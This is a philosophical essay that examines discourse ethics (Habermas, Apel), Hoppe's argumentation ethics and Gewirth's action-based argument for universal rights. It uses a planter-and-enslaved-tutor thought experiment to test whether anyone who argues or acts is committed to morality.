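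According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, neither Habermas's critics nor his followers, with the possible exception of William Rehg, think (U) follows logically from the two premises. They disagree about what to do instead of deriving it that way.

Seyla Benhabib thought (U) redundant. She proposed keeping (D) and supporting it with two moral premises, "universal respect" and "egalitarian reciprocity". This is more candid, and it probably describes what most supporters of discourse ethics already believe. But the planter does not respect everyone, so he can reject the first premise. Gordon Finlayson takes (U) to be an inference to the best explanation, which rests on further premises from Habermas's theory of how modern societies developed.

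Ndayambaje (2017), in *What Goes Wrong in Habermas's Pragmatic Justification of (U)?*, criticizes both the premises and the conclusion of the derivation. The paper argues that the presuppositions of argument have only a "fiduciary" status, which suggests that arguers take them on trust. It also distinguishes "perspectival" from "comprehensive" universalization. The farmers in the valley illustrate the point about trust. They may have to trust that they have left nobody out if they are to take their agreement seriously. But they could still be wrong, perhaps because there is a sixth farm beyond the next bend, and then what they have agreed on is not something everyone could accept.

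Other critics accuse Habermas of arguing in a circle, because he builds into the rules of argument the morality he then derives from them. He replies that the rules have no moral content. A discussion is open to everyone only in the sense that nobody restricts access to it, not in the sense that its conclusions bind everyone. Participants owe each other equal speaking rights and truthfulness as participants in an argument. The ban on coercion covers the exchange of reasons, not how people treat each other elsewhere. On this account, moral obligation comes from the norms that people bring into the discussion, such as the custom about the stream, and argument only selects among them.

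The reply shows that the rules of argument are free of moral content, but not that the premise about justification is, and that premise is where the moral content seems to come in. The reply also makes the derivation harder to complete, because if the ban on coercion applies only during the discussion, the upstream farmer can obey it and still threaten his neighbour afterwards.

### How Habermas changed the argument

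In 1983 Habermas justified (U) first and then inferred (D) from it, although he never made clear how that inference worked. In *Between Facts and Norms* (1992) he reversed the order, making (D) a general principle about all norms of action, legal as well as moral, and (U) the form (D) takes for moral questions.

Velasco connects the change with a complaint by Albrecht Wellmer, who said that (U) mixed up a test of what is morally right with a test of what makes a democratic law legitimate. The two can differ, since a water board may have every right to set a fee by the proper procedure even if a different fee would have been fairer. Making (D) neutral let Habermas treat the two questions separately, but it also made (D) less useful for a proof of morality. Kettner, whose own version of Apel's argument starts from the aim of discourse, thought the original project had disappeared, because Habermas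 was no longer showing that the moral point of view follows from what makes communication succeed.

By the late 1990s Habermas was describing (U) as "a proposal arrived at abductively". Abduction is inference to the best explanation, as when someone sees wet streets and concludes that it has rained. He imagines people in a modern society who no longer share a religion or a way of life but still argue about right and wrong as though there were answers. They do not want to settle their conflicts by violence or mere compromise, and all they have left in common is the practice of arguing. They adopt (U) as a rule that would make sense of that practice, and they keep it as long as it is useful and does not lead to conclusions they find absurd. Habermas expects (U) to select norms such as human rights.

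Habermas did not give up the derivation completely. He worried that people who arrived at (U) in this way might have built European prejudices into it. To address this, he returned to the presuppositions of argument, which he believed exist in every culture, and combined them with (D) to support (U). But he called this only a sketch and said it needed support from a historical theory of modernization even to be plausible.

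Someone can reject the best explanation of a practice without contradicting himself. An abductive argument for (U) therefore doesn't show that the sceptic is inconsistent, even if (U) is the best account of what people in plural societies are doing when they argue about justice. The upstream farmer might say that people in the valley argue about water because fighting over it is expensive, and that this explains their behaviour well enough. Habermas's later argument also assumes from the start that people want to resolve their conflicts by communicating, a choice that the sceptic he addressed in 1983 declines to make.

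### The dispute with Apel

Apel thought these retreats were unnecessary. He and Habermas argued for decades about whether the presuppositions of argument can have a final justification and whether they are moral. Velasco thinks they made the dispute worse by conflating the two questions, and that Apel was closer to the truth about justification and Habermas about morality.

Habermas regarded a list of presuppositions as a hypothesis that the philosopher has to check against cases, much like a linguist's description of the grammar that native speakers already follow. Performative self-contradiction helps the philosopher find the rules but does not prove them. Velasco objects that treating a rule as a hypothesis makes no sense if denying it really is contradictory, because no future case could then count against it. The philosopher may still have made a mistake, as a mathematician may in a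 proof, but the only way to show this is to deny the rule without contradiction.

Velasco seems right about what a successful proof would establish, but this helps Apel only with rules that pass the test. The rule "Speakers claim that what they say is true" may well pass, but "Anyone who can speak may take part" probably does not, since planters who debate only among themselves are still arguing.

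Apel believed he could prove in a single step that everyone who argues must accept his basic norm and that the norm binds them in the rest of their lives. Habermas denied the second part, and Velasco supports him with a dilemma. If the sceptic is arguing about a matter of fact, or about whether moral norms can be justified at all, he has to treat the other arguers as equals during the argument, but nothing follows about how he should treat them afterwards. If the philosopher starts instead from moral argument, in which people try to find out which norms deserve everyone's assent, he may get something like (U), but only for people who take part in moral argument, and the sceptic still has no answer to why he should take part.

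Habermas himself starts from everyday life. People grow up with obligations to one another and ask each other for reasons long before they encounter philosophy, and they turn to argument when one of their norms becomes doubtful. In a note to his essay, Apel conceded a claim of this general kind about human beings but denied that it could replace a final justification, because a sceptic can regard it as a mere fact that does not bind him. The planter could regard his own upbringing in the same way.

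In 2020 Habermas acknowledged that there would have been no discourse ethics without Apel, but regretted that Apel had drawn his colleagues away to the "secondary theme" of its final justification. Velasco finds the remark strange because Habermas had spent many years attacking that justification. But the remark fits Habermas's theory as it had developed by then. As Velasco reconstructs it, the argument for (U) works only on an opponent who has grown up among other people, knows what it is to have a moral obligation, and can connect that knowledge with what he owes to those he argues with. Most human beings probably meet this description, but a rational agent, in the thin sense of the term, need not.

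## Whether one can follow the rules of argument and reject morality

Suppose a planter owns a man who tutors his children, and on most evenings the two debate whether slavery is wrong. The planter lets the tutor say whatever he likes. When the tutor says that a man who runs a school can evidently run his own life, the planter admits that he was wrong to call slaves helpless and never uses that argument again. Yet he keeps the tutor enslaved. The economist Leland Yeager described a similar pair in *Breakthrough or Buncombe?* (1988), a symposium in the libertarian magazine *Liberty*. He thought that such debates had probably happened and that neither man need contradict himself by taking part.

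If arguing has rules that nobody can consistently deny while arguing, the planter follows them until he leaves the debate at ten o'clock. It is still an open question whether they commit him to anything afterwards, and whether he would contradict himself by leaving in a less honourable way.

### Refusing to argue

He could send the tutor to bed instead of arguing. A performative self-contradiction requires an assertion, so he avoids one by saying nothing about slavery. The philosopher Douglas Rasmussen, another contributor to the symposium, observed that many people don't want to justify their beliefs and that it never occurs to others to try. Rasmussen added that if Thrasymachus is right that might makes right, he has no reason to argue with Socrates, since he can use force instead.

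In his 1983 essay, Habermas answered this sceptic much as Apel had answered Popper's irrationalist. He said a person could leave behind the everyday life in which people make claims on each other and answer them only by taking refuge in suicide or serious mental illness. But the planter can avoid one subject without leaving that life. His everyday dealings do involve obligations, but they are the ones his society taught him, and in a slave society they include returning runaways.

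Apel replied that even private thought is a kind of argument. When the planter lies awake wondering whether to sell the tutor, he weighs reasons on both sides. Kettner adds that nobody could learn to argue in complete isolation, but anyone who has learned can argue in his own head by taking the parts of speaker and listener in turn.

This makes argument much harder to avoid, since someone who never weighed reasons would hardly be a rational agent, but it does not make the planter's silence inconsistent. His only opponent is imaginary, and he can treat that opponent fairly by thinking carefully. He also doesn't owe anything to real people merely because he learned to argue from them. Even if a slave taught him to read, being able to read would not commit him to abolition. Rasmussen imagined a philosopher-king who controls what everyone else does with their bodies and debates only with himself,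 and he saw nothing impossible in it.

Kettner also considers the person who sees that he is breaking the rules of argument and does not care, a figure he borrows from Enoch's parallel objection about agency. Kettner warns that others will stop taking this person seriously. He adds that if people stopped minding performative self-contradictions, everyone would lose an impartial way to settle disputes about what to believe and a way to keep improving the reasons they share. That would be a disaster, but the planter's silence about slavery does not cause it. The planter therefore has very little reason to submit slavery to argument, even though he has a reason to want argument to survive.

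### Choosing whom to argue with

The planter might debate slavery only with his neighbours instead of refusing to argue. He would still be arguing, though the debate would fall short of Kettner's open discourse. Kettner accepts that people in apparently every culture settle disagreements by argument, and that cultures differ greatly in whom they allow to take part. He associates the demand for the widest possible participation with an Enlightenment ideal of a good common life.

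The planter would struggle to defend the claim that he has shown everyone could accept slavery, but he can make the weaker claim that he and his neighbours have found no good objection to it. He could even consider slaves' objections without inviting any slaves to the discussion, by reading the memoirs of people who escaped, listing everything they say against slavery, and answering each point as well as he can. He would then have suppressed no arguments, even though he excluded the people most likely to make them.

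He will probably miss something this way, because the authors cannot reply to him. That makes him a worse inquirer than he could be, but it doesn't make him inconsistent.

### Arguing strategically

The planter might also debate with the tutor to amuse his guests, or to find out who is planning to escape. If he admitted this, the tutor could no longer take his remarks as an attempt to find the truth. But as long as he hides it, nothing he says conflicts with what he appears to presuppose. He is deceiving the tutor, and to succeed he has to keep his story consistent.

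Habermas thought that strategic speech was parasitic on sincere speech, since a trick like this works only because people usually talk in order to understand each other. Steinhoff (2009), in *The Philosophy of Jürgen Habermas*, rejects this argument, along with all of Habermas's other arguments that communicative action is more than a way of pursuing one's ends. Habermas also judges how rational people's dealings with each other are by whether they could, if necessary, give reasons for what they say. Steinhoff objects that this test concerns the talk that accompanies an action and not the action itself. If the planter and the tutor carry a piano upstairs together, whether it is rational for the tutor to help depends on what he wants and what will happen to him if he refuses, not on whether he can defend what he says along the way.

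Kettner is more sympathetic to discourse ethics than Steinhoff is, but in *Discourse Ethics beyond Apel and Habermas* he too calls the contrast between strategic and communicative action only "purportedly deep". Even if Habermas is right that deception depends on sincerity, this implies little about what the planter has reason to do. A counterfeiter depends on real money, which gives him a reason to hope that other people keep using it, but not a reason to stop counterfeiting.

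### Arguing in good faith and keeping the slave

Yeager's planter uses none of these evasions. He wants to know whether slavery is wrong, and he follows the rules because he thinks they help him find out. In *Ethik und Dialog* (1986), Albrecht Wellmer explained how he can do this without accepting any moral duty to the tutor. Wellmer distinguished duties of rationality, which concern arguments no matter who makes them, from moral duties, which concern people no matter how good their arguments are. The planter owes the tutor's remark about the school the same attention he would give it in a newspaper. By contrast, a moral duty not to own the tutor would hold even if the tutor argued badly, and it would also protect the tutor's baby, who cannot argue at all.

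Wellmer also pointed out that a duty not to suppress arguments does not determine whom one must argue with, what about, or when one may stop. Apel therefore seems to confuse the two kinds of duty when he claims that the rules of argument are already moral norms. Schelkshorn, working within discourse ethics, similarly charges it with an "intellectualistic fallacy" in *Dialogical reason and the foundations of intercultural ethics* because it reduces morality to norms of discourse.

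The planter's continued disagreement need not show that his good faith is a sham, even if the aim of argument is agreement. Kettner thinks that arguers aim at a consensus based on reasons, but he allows that they can also reach what he calls reflective disagreement. They then understand why they differ and can see what is reasonable or unreasonable in each position, given everything else they agree about. If the planter and the tutor find that they differ only over whether a slave's suffering is a reason for his owner to free him, they may have argued as well as anyone could.

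Suppose the tutor convinces the planter that slavery is wrong, but the planter keeps him enslaved anyway because he likes the income. The planter's conduct now conflicts with his beliefs. But he got the belief from the tutor's reasons, and the rules of argument only ensured that he heard them. Another planter who followed the same rules and found the reasons unconvincing would have no such conflict. Steinhoff also distinguishes between whether a norm is justified and whether it is rational to observe it, so even if the tutor won the argument completely, it would remain open whether the planter has reason to free him.

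Perhaps the best reply on Apel's side is that slavery spoils the debate. The tutor may keep his best objections to himself because the planter can sell him. If the planter were an honest inquirer, he would want to remove that fear, but he could do so with a binding promise that the tutor will not suffer for anything he says. Even if only freedom would make the tutor speak openly, the planter would have a reason to free him for the sake of better conversation, but no such reason to free the field hands, with whom he never talks.

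Kettner's own account of the morality inside argument is close to this. He says that arguers must take seriously how what they do in the argument affects each other, for good or ill, as beings who respond to reasons. This forbids the planter to threaten the tutor with a whipping when the planter is losing, or to get the tutor drunk beforehand. But Kettner holds that anyone who habitually extends this respect to the rest of his life has adopted an "ethos", a particular moral stance to which there are alternatives. The rules of argument do not imply this ethos, so the planter can respect the tutor as a reasoner from eight until ten and treat him as property for the rest of the day. Kettner thinks that committed supporters of discourse ethics will find the ethos congenial, but the planter does not.

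### Hoppe's argument for self-ownership

The economist and philosopher Hans-Hermann Hoppe, who wrote his doctorate under Habermas, thought that he could show that the planter contradicts himself after all. His argument is about the tutor's body instead of the rules of conversation. He sets it out in Mises Wire's *A Primer on Hoppe’s Argumentation Ethics*, where it runs roughly as follows:

1. People can justify a claim only by argument. Anyone who disputes this is arguing.
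2. So nobody can justify an ethical principle if its content conflicts with what he presupposes in arguing for it.
3. Arguing is an action, and it requires scarce means, beginning with the speaker's body.
4. People who argue recognise each other's exclusive control over their own bodies. This is how they can disagree about everything else and still agree that they disagree.
5. So anyone who argues presupposes that each person has a right to exclusive control of his own body.
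6. Arguers also have to stay alive, which they could not do if nobody had a right to control anything except his body. So they presuppose rights to other things as well.
7. These rights must belong to whoever first puts an unowned thing to use. If latecomers had an equal claim, nobody could use anything without first getting their consent, and everyone would starve while waiting for it.
8. So nobody can justify any ethic except one of self-ownership and private property.

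If this argument works, the planter cannot justify owning the tutor, and a government cannot justify taxing anyone, because taxation takes property from its first user, or from someone who got it from him by consent, and gives it to a latecomer.

Hoppe is more modest than Apel about authority. In Mises Daily's *Argumentation and Self-Ownership*, he says that calling his ethic just does not imply that anyone ought to act on it. Rasmussen therefore asked what difference the proof makes, even if it is sound. Hoppe replied that one could ask the same about the proof that one and one make two, since people are free to act as if they made three. His reply is a fair defence of a proof, but it implies that the planter who ignores Hoppe is mistaken only about what he can justify.

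### Using a body and owning it

Most of the objections in the symposium were to steps 4 and 5. Mitchell Jones pointed out that a person must control his vocal apparatus to speak, but that this is different from having a *right* to control it. Similarly, a person must have eaten to be able to argue, but he could have eaten stolen food. David Friedman proposed an ethic on which people own half their waking hours and must spend the other half working for others. A person could defend this ethic without inconsistency during the eight hours a day that he owns.

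Hoppe answered that his critics were citing slavery as if he had denied that it existed. He had argued that nobody could justify it, and he thought no fact about the world could refute such a proof. Murphy and Callahan, who share most of his political views, think he missed the point (*Hans-Hermann Hoppe’s Argumentation Ethic*, 2006). His conclusion may be immune to evidence, but one of his premises is that a person must own himself in order to argue, and every slave who has argued is a counterexample.

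They compare Hoppe with an imaginary follower of Henry George, the nineteenth-century land reformer, who argues that because anyone who debates with him has to let him stand somewhere, nobody can consistently deny that everyone is entitled to a piece of land. Hoppe would presumably reply that standing on a spot during a debate does not make anyone its owner, but by the same reasoning, neither does using one's tongue make one the owner of it. The planter can therefore make the monstrous claim that he is lending the tutor his voice for the evening, much as a landlord lets a room, without contradicting himself.

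Hoppe can avoid the counterexample by claiming only that arguers must accept the right, not that they have it. But then he has to show why they must accept it. The planter has to believe that the tutor can speak, and he has to let him speak if he wants to hear what the tutor thinks. Neither requires the planter to believe that the tutor would be entitled to speak if the planter withdrew his permission.

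Murphy and Callahan argue that even if Hoppe could get from use to ownership, he would get much less of it than he wants:

- A person can argue with one kidney and no legs, so an arguer could still consistently favour taking a kidney by force for someone who needs it.
- The ownership would last only as long as the debate. An arguer who is not forcing anyone to do anything now can consistently defend conscription in wartime.
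- It would extend only to people in the debate. Aristotle could grant self-ownership to the Greeks he argued with and still defend the enslavement of barbarians.

### What the defenders say

Kinsella (2002) replies to each of these points in *Defending Argumentation Ethics*, which he later expanded. On the kidney, he quotes Hoppe's answer that the critics confuse the physiology of argument with its logic. Hoppe says that when I argue with someone instead of fighting him, I treat him as a separate person with his own body, not just as a mouth and a brain. This is a sensible description of how most people see each other, but it doesn't show that an arguer *must* see the other person's body as off limits. Someone who favours compulsory kidney donation can agree that the kidney is part of a separate person.

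On conscription, Kinsella says that people always justify actions before or after performing them, so the limits on what they can justify also apply to what they do later. He is right that a sound justification still holds after the conversation ends. Murphy and Callahan agree, but they deny that the conditions for having a conversation limit everything people may defend in it. A cinema can have a good reason to forbid talking during the film, although nobody can debate the rule while obeying it. Similarly, someone could peacefully try to persuade a man that clubbing him would be right, even though nobody can persuade a man by clubbing him.

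Kinsella's reply to Aristotle appeals to universalizability, a version of "Treat like cases alike". He says that Aristotle would have to show a difference "objectively grounded in the nature of things". Aristotle thought there was one because he believed that barbarians were less rational than Greeks. He was wrong, but showing this takes evidence about barbarians, and a false belief about them is not a self-contradiction. A planter can avoid self-contradiction without that false belief if he holds that anyone with a slave mother is a slave, and accepts that he would be one too if his mother were a slave.

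Kinsella also has an argument that does not depend on who takes part in debates. Each person controls his own body directly, whereas anyone else can control it only indirectly, by force or threats. A rule that lets one person own another therefore guarantees conflict, and the purpose of property rules is to avoid conflict. Someone who argues peacefully shows that he values peace, so he cannot consistently defend such a rule.

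This is a better argument against slavery than the appeal to tongues and kidneys, but it assumes that a person who prefers peace on one occasion always prefers it. The planter argues peacefully in the evening because he wants to hear the tutor's reasons. In the morning he wants cotton and is willing to use force to get it. He could also say that slaveholding is peaceful as long as the slaves obey. Kinsella would answer that obedience under threat is not peace, and most people would agree. But the planter would need some moral reason to blame his own threat, rather than the slave's resistance, for breaking the peace.

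Libertarians disagree about whether Hoppe's argument succeeds. In *Argumentation Ethics, Self-Ownership, and Hohfeldian Analysis of Rights*, Dominiak (2023) argues that Wesley Hohfeld's analysis of rights, properly construed, supports Hoppe's premise. Hohfeld, an American jurist, separated several things that people call rights. In his terms, a liberty to speak means only that the speaker has no duty to be silent, whereas a claim to speak means that others have a duty to let him. But the planter seems to grant his tutor a liberty that the planter can revoke. *Limited Self-Ownership*, an article in the same journal, concludes that Hoppe's argument fails even on the most generous reading.

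### One method and several moralities

Kinsella remarks that Apel and Habermas used the method to reach social-democratic results. Those results differ substantially from Hoppe's. Suppose that slavery has ended and the legislature proposes to tax the great estates to feed the freed people who left them with nothing. Apel's norm, which requires people to take up every need that they can reconcile with everyone else's, would probably require the tax. Under Habermas's (U), the answer would depend on whether everyone could freely accept the tax's effects. According to Hoppe, anyone who argues for the tax contradicts himself by doing so.

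These arguments reach incompatible conclusions, so they cannot all be right, but one of them still might be. Two mathematicians can also reach incompatible results because one has made a slip, but they can usually find it by going through the proofs together. Miller, in *Kant, Hegel, and Habermas*, points out that arguers have no comparable method. Even if they all accept the rules of argument, they may disagree about whether a speaker has contradicted himself, and no further principle settles the matter. Hoppe's argument has caused disagreement of a kind that "I do not exist" does not. The libertarian economist Murray Rothbard said that Hoppe had deduced a theory of rights from self-evident axioms, while Yeager, who also favoured capitalism and broad property rights, found only "a tissue of bald assertions".

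The trouble seems to have the same source in each case. People who are arguing treat each other decently in certain ways, such as listening, letting each other finish, and not hitting each other. A philosopher can describe this decency as respect for people's needs, or as respect for their bodies and the things they were the first to use. A good conversation is consistent with both descriptions but does not imply either.

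Murphy and Callahan imagine a defender of Hoppe who admits that slaves can argue but says they do so at an unfair disadvantage, so that a debate is fair only if both sides have full libertarian rights. They reply that, by the same reasoning, a labourer who owns no land and lives on his weekly wage cannot debate fairly with his employer. This turns a defence of private property into an argument for redistributing it. How free and secure two people must be before their debate counts as fair is itself a moral question, which the planter and his tutor could also debate.

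## Gewirth's argument from the needs of action to rights for all

The planter can refuse to argue about slavery, but he cannot avoid acting. He buys seed, writes to his broker and sells his cotton, and refusing to argue is also something he chooses to do. The American philosopher Alan Gewirth (1912–2004) therefore started from action instead of argument. In *Reason and Morality* (1978), he argued that anyone who acts for a purpose has to claim a right to freedom and well-being, and then has to grant the same right to everyone else who acts. If Gewirth is right, the planter contradicts himself by denying that his slaves have a right to be free, even if he never discusses it.

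### What an agent has to accept from his own standpoint

Gewirth asked what the planter himself has to accept, given that he is trying to get something done. An observer could report that the planter needs food, sleep and the use of his hands, but Gewirth agreed with Hume's followers that nothing follows from this about what anyone ought to do. So he did not infer from people's needs that they have rights to what they need.

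Gewirth called an argument dialectical if it starts from what a person believes or claims and works out what else that person must accept. Most such arguments start from beliefs that the person might not have had. If the planter is a Christian, for example, an abolitionist can argue from the Gospels, but that argument will not persuade an atheist. Gewirth wanted to use only judgments that every agent must make because of what acting involves. He called this the dialectically necessary method, as Capps and Pattinson explain in *The Past, Present and Future of Ethical Rationalism*. A claim is dialectically necessary for a person if he cannot reject it and still understand himself as an agent. Gewirth therefore looked for a clash between what a person denies and what he must accept in order to act, whereas Apel had looked for performative self-contradictions.

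Gewirth's method lets him conclude only that every rational agent must *hold* that all agents have rights, not that all agents have them, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Gewirth (1912-2004)* points out. Gewirth thought this was enough for practical purposes, because a rational agent can only go by what he is justified in thinking he ought to do. A moral realist may want more, but this conclusion would be enough to show that the planter is inconsistent.

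### The steps

Each line of the argument is something that the agent has to accept about himself:

1. I act for a purpose that I have chosen.
2. So I count my purpose as good.
3. I need freedom and well-being to succeed in my purposes, whatever they are.
4. So I must have freedom and well-being.
5. So other people ought not to take them from me.
6. So I have a right to them.
7. I have this right simply because I am an agent with purposes.
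8. So every agent has this right.

"Good" in step 2 does not mean morally good, or even good for the agent. A burglar counts the silver as good in the sense that he thinks it worth the trouble of breaking in. By freedom, Gewirth meant control over one's own behaviour through informed and unforced choice, which violence, deception and addiction can all take away. He divided well-being into three levels:

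- Basic well-being is what a person needs in order to act at all, such as life, health and food.
- Nonsubtractive well-being is what he needs to keep the abilities he has, which he may lose if others rob him, slander him or break their promises to him.
- Additive well-being is what he needs to become able to do more, such as education, income and self-esteem.

Slaves act for purposes, just as they can argue, which was a problem for Hoppe's argument. Gewirth avoids this problem because he does not claim that a person without freedom is unable to act. An enslaved tutor can plan a lesson, but his owner can stop almost anything he plans, so the tutor has reason to want his freedom whatever else he wants.

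Few critics object to the first four steps. If those steps are sound and the rest of the argument follows, every agent is committed to what Gewirth called the Principle of Generic Consistency. It reads "Act in accord with the generic rights of your recipients", and it covers the agent's own rights too. Recipients are the people an action affects, and generic rights are rights to freedom and well-being. The principle rules out slavery. It also requires people to help those who cannot secure freedom and well-being by their own efforts, unless helping would mean giving up something comparable. When rights conflict, rights to basic well-being take priority.

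This is far more content than Apel or Habermas drew from the rules of argument, but it covers only agents, and the tutor's baby does not yet act for purposes. Gewirth gave young children and animals rights in proportion to how close they are to being agents. Capps and Pattinson reject this and rely on precaution instead. They argue that because nobody can be certain who is an agent, agents have some duties to protect beings that seem to be only partly agents.

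### From needing something to having a right to it

In *After Virtue*, Alasdair MacIntyre objected to Gewirth's step from needs to rights. He accepted that every agent needs some freedom and well-being, but thought that claiming to need something is different in type from claiming a right to it. If a person has a right to something, others ought not to stop him from having it, but nothing follows about what they ought to do merely from his needing it. MacIntyre added that people can claim rights only where there are social rules about who is entitled to what, and that not all societies have had such rules. He compared claiming a right without them to writing a cheque in a society without money.

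The historical point is the weaker of the two. In *Can Utilitarianism Justify Any Moral Rights?*, Gewirth noted that slaves have claimed rights against masters who recognised no rule in the slaves' favour. MacIntyre could reply that these slaves lived among people who had the idea of a right, even if the masters kept its benefits for themselves. But the planter also lives among such people, and he has a deed to his land. The difference between a need and a right matters more, because Gewirth has to get from needs to rights without a moral premise.

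He tried to do so by showing that an agent who denies his right contradicts himself. Suppose the planter says he has no right to freedom and well-being. Then he must accept that others have no duty to leave his freedom and well-being alone. So others may take them, and it is permissible for him to be without them. But he accepted in step 4 that he must have them.

The planter contradicts himself here only if "must" and "may" refer to the same standard. Gewirth says that they do, and that the standard is what the agent needs to act. By that standard, others may not enslave the planter. He can accept this, since it means only that being enslaved would be bad for his plans. Similarly, a chess player who wants to win must keep her queen, and by the standard of what she needs, her opponent may not take it, but she does not think he owes it to her to leave the queen alone.

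Gewirth would answer that she can give up chess, but nobody who still has purposes can stop needing freedom and well-being. The planter therefore cannot escape his need, but it does not obviously bind anyone else. Gewirth called the right in step 6 "prudential" because it rests on the agent's own interests, and compared it with a legal right, which rests on the law. But a legal right binds the planter's neighbour because both are subject to the same law, and the neighbour is not subject to the planter's interests.

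The planter can also decline to say anything about what others may do. The philosopher Martin Golding raised this possibility on behalf of the amoralist, who does not use words like "right" and so neither claims a right nor denies one. Gewirth had considered the objection himself and admitted that it would be conclusive if an agent could do without such words altogether. He argued that no agent can:

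1. If only doing X will save the amoralist's life, he has to accept "I ought to do X".
2. So he has to accept "I ought to be free to do X".
3. So he has to accept "Others ought not to interfere with my doing X".

The first of these seems right, since an amoralist who wants to live has to think that he ought to get out of the way of a falling tree. The second is doubtful. A captured officer may think that he ought to escape and that his guards, who are soldiers too, ought to stop him. Gewirth could reply that the officer is using two standards, and that by the standard of his own army's needs the guards ought to let him go. But then "the guards ought to let him go" means only that letting him go would help his army. The officer can believe that without thinking that the guards owe it to him to let him go, or even have any reason to.

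### Beyleveld's repairs and a computer's check

Deryck Beyleveld, a legal philosopher, has spent much of his career defending Gewirth. In *The Dialectical Necessity of Morality* (1991), he argued that critics resist the argument because they misunderstand its method, and he rebuilt it with Gewirth's approval. He starts from the rule that a person should take the necessary means to his purpose or give the purpose up. Anyone who rejects this rule does not understand what it is to do one thing for the sake of another. Since freedom and well-being are means to every purpose, an agent must accept that he ought to defend them, unless he is willing to become less able to act. Beyleveld adds this condition because a person need not want to remain an agent, and may consent to an anaesthetic or even choose to die.

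To derive a right from this, Beyleveld (2013), in *Williams' False Dilemma*, lists the views an agent might take of people who interfere with his freedom against his will. He might think that they must interfere, that they have a right to, that they have a duty not to, or that they have neither a right nor a duty in the matter. Only the view that they have a duty not to interfere requires him to oppose them. Beyleveld concludes that the agent has to take that view, since he has to oppose them anyway.

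But a person may have to oppose something for reasons that have nothing to do with other people's duties. The chess player thinks her opponent has no duty to take her queen or to spare it. That belief would allow her to lose the queen, but she has to protect it because she wants to win. The planter can likewise think that nobody has any duties to him and still have strong reason to fight off an attacker.

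Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2019), in *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories*, tested the argument's logic with Isabelle, a program that checks formal proofs. The argument passed, but they first had to add premises that Gewirth had not stated. One is that if something ought to happen, it ought to be possible. Another is that someone is interfering with a state of affairs exactly when it cannot come about. This has the odd result that if an earthquake traps a person who then cannot escape, someone must be interfering with the escape.

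The most important premise in their version is that if something is necessarily good for an agent and can happen, then it ought to happen. This "ought" is not relative to anyone, because their logic cannot express that something ought to happen from the planter's standpoint but not from his neighbour's. So if the planter's freedom is necessarily good for him, it simply ought to exist, and his right to it follows quickly. The check therefore shows that the conclusion follows from these premises. It also shows that MacIntyre's gap between needs and rights lies in the premise about goodness, which the planter can reject.

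Fuenmayor and Benzmüller mention that Kornai (2014) proposed building artificial general intelligence on Gewirth's principle, so that a machine that recognised itself and human beings as agents would have to respect human rights or contradict itself. Gewirth's derivation is not needed if the principle is built into the machine, but for a machine that merely acts and reasons, the safeguard depends on whether the step from needs to rights is sound.

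### Whether the right belongs to agents as such

A different planter might insist that he has a right to his freedom, but only because his mother was free. Gewirth has to rule this out before he can extend the right to everyone, and he does so with what Beyleveld calls the Argument from the Sufficiency of Agency. On this planter's view, he would have had no right to his freedom if his mother had been a slave. But he would still have been an agent, and every agent has to claim the right, so he would have had to both claim and deny it.

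Capps and Pattinson call this step crucial, but it has the weakness that Stroud found in transcendental arguments, which is that an agent may have to claim something that is not true. The planter can say that if he had been born a slave, he would have had to claim a right that he did not have. Saying this is uncomfortable, because he then cannot treat having to claim the right as evidence that he has it, but he does not contradict himself.

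Beyleveld replies that an agent who follows the method may appeal only to what every agent has to accept, which does not include free birth. This keeps the planter from using his birth as a premise, but it does not show that agency is enough to give someone the right, rather than just enough to make him claim it.

Williams rejected the argument as a whole, but he agreed that if being an agent is enough to give one person a right, it must be enough for everyone. He thought the mistake came earlier, when the agent first claimed a right. The planter who would fight an enslaver without saying that the enslaver had wronged him never makes that claim.

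### One dose of medicine

Suppose Albert and Brenda, to use Beyleveld's names, have caught a deadly fever a week's walk from the nearest town. They have one dose of the medicine that cures it, and half a dose would save neither. The dose is in Brenda's bag, and Albert is stronger than she is.

Albert has a reason to take the dose because he will die without it. That reason, like the farmers' reasons for wanting water, could be agent-relative (a reason for him) or agent-neutral (a reason for anyone). If it is agent-neutral, Albert has the same kind of reason to save Brenda as to save himself, and he needs further justification for robbing her. If it is agent-relative, he can say that he ought to take the dose and that she ought to keep it from him.

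An egoist thinks that all reasons are agent-relative and come from the agent's own good. Sidgwick, in *The Methods of Ethics*, defined egoism as the view that each individual should take his own greatest happiness as his ultimate end. He thought that an egoist who says only this cannot be argued out of it. A careful egoist does not add that his happiness is good from the point of view of the universe, because an opponent could then object that, from that point of view, his happiness matters no more than anyone else's.

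Such an egoist thinks that all agents, including Brenda, ought to protect themselves, and he admits that she reasons as well as he does, so he is not making an exception of himself. He can say without contradiction that he and Brenda each ought to take the dose, because he means that each has reason to *try* to get it, and two people can have good reason to try for something that only one can get.

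If "others ought not to take my freedom and well-being" in Gewirth's argument expresses an agent-relative reason of Albert's, he has to accept it. But it then generalises only to the claim that each agent has reason to keep others from taking *his own* freedom and well-being, which gives Albert no reason to leave Brenda alone. If it means instead that others have a reason to leave Albert alone, it generalises to a claim that protects Brenda, but Albert did not have to accept it.

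R. M. Hare similarly complained that if other people "prudentially ought" to do something, they ought to do it in their own interest, not Albert's. Bauhn (2024), in *Gewirthian Prudence, Generic Agency, and Moral Rights*, quotes Gewirth's answer that Hare had misplaced "prudentially". Albert prudentially *says* that others ought to leave him alone, meaning that he says it with a view to his own interests. This explains why Albert might say it but doesn't show that he believes it, since a salesman can say, for his own benefit and without believing it, that his customers ought to buy a new carriage.

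White's *If You Can Understand This Essay, Then You Have Moral Rights* addresses the argument to the reader and uses a case much like the medicine one. You will freeze unless you take White's coat, and your best chance is to kill him without warning. White says that at the prudential stage you are obliged to try, but that later you have to admit that killing him would be wrong, because you claimed your own rights merely as an agent and he is an agent too. To get you to claim those rights, he asks whether you may resist someone who is trying to stop you from breathing. You may, and he infers that your attacker has no right to stop you.

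In Hohfeld's terms, this gives you only a liberty to resist, which does not imply that your attacker has a duty to stop. Albert and Brenda could each have a liberty to fight for the dose, and neither would wrong the other by fighting.

Gewirth's principle gives a better answer. Brenda may keep the medicine, since she would lose as much by giving it up as Albert would gain, and Albert may not take it from her. Most people would probably agree. But the egoist asks why he has to accept the principle, and he doesn't accept "it gives the right answer" as a reason.

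### Whether Albert and Brenda have the same reason

Williams made the egoist's point in general terms when he wrote that one person's reasons for doing something "are not in themselves reasons for another's doing anything". Albert necessarily wants his own freedom, but not necessarily Brenda's. Williams also asked why Albert should claim a right only to freedom, and not to the success of all his projects, if wanting something were enough to ground a right.

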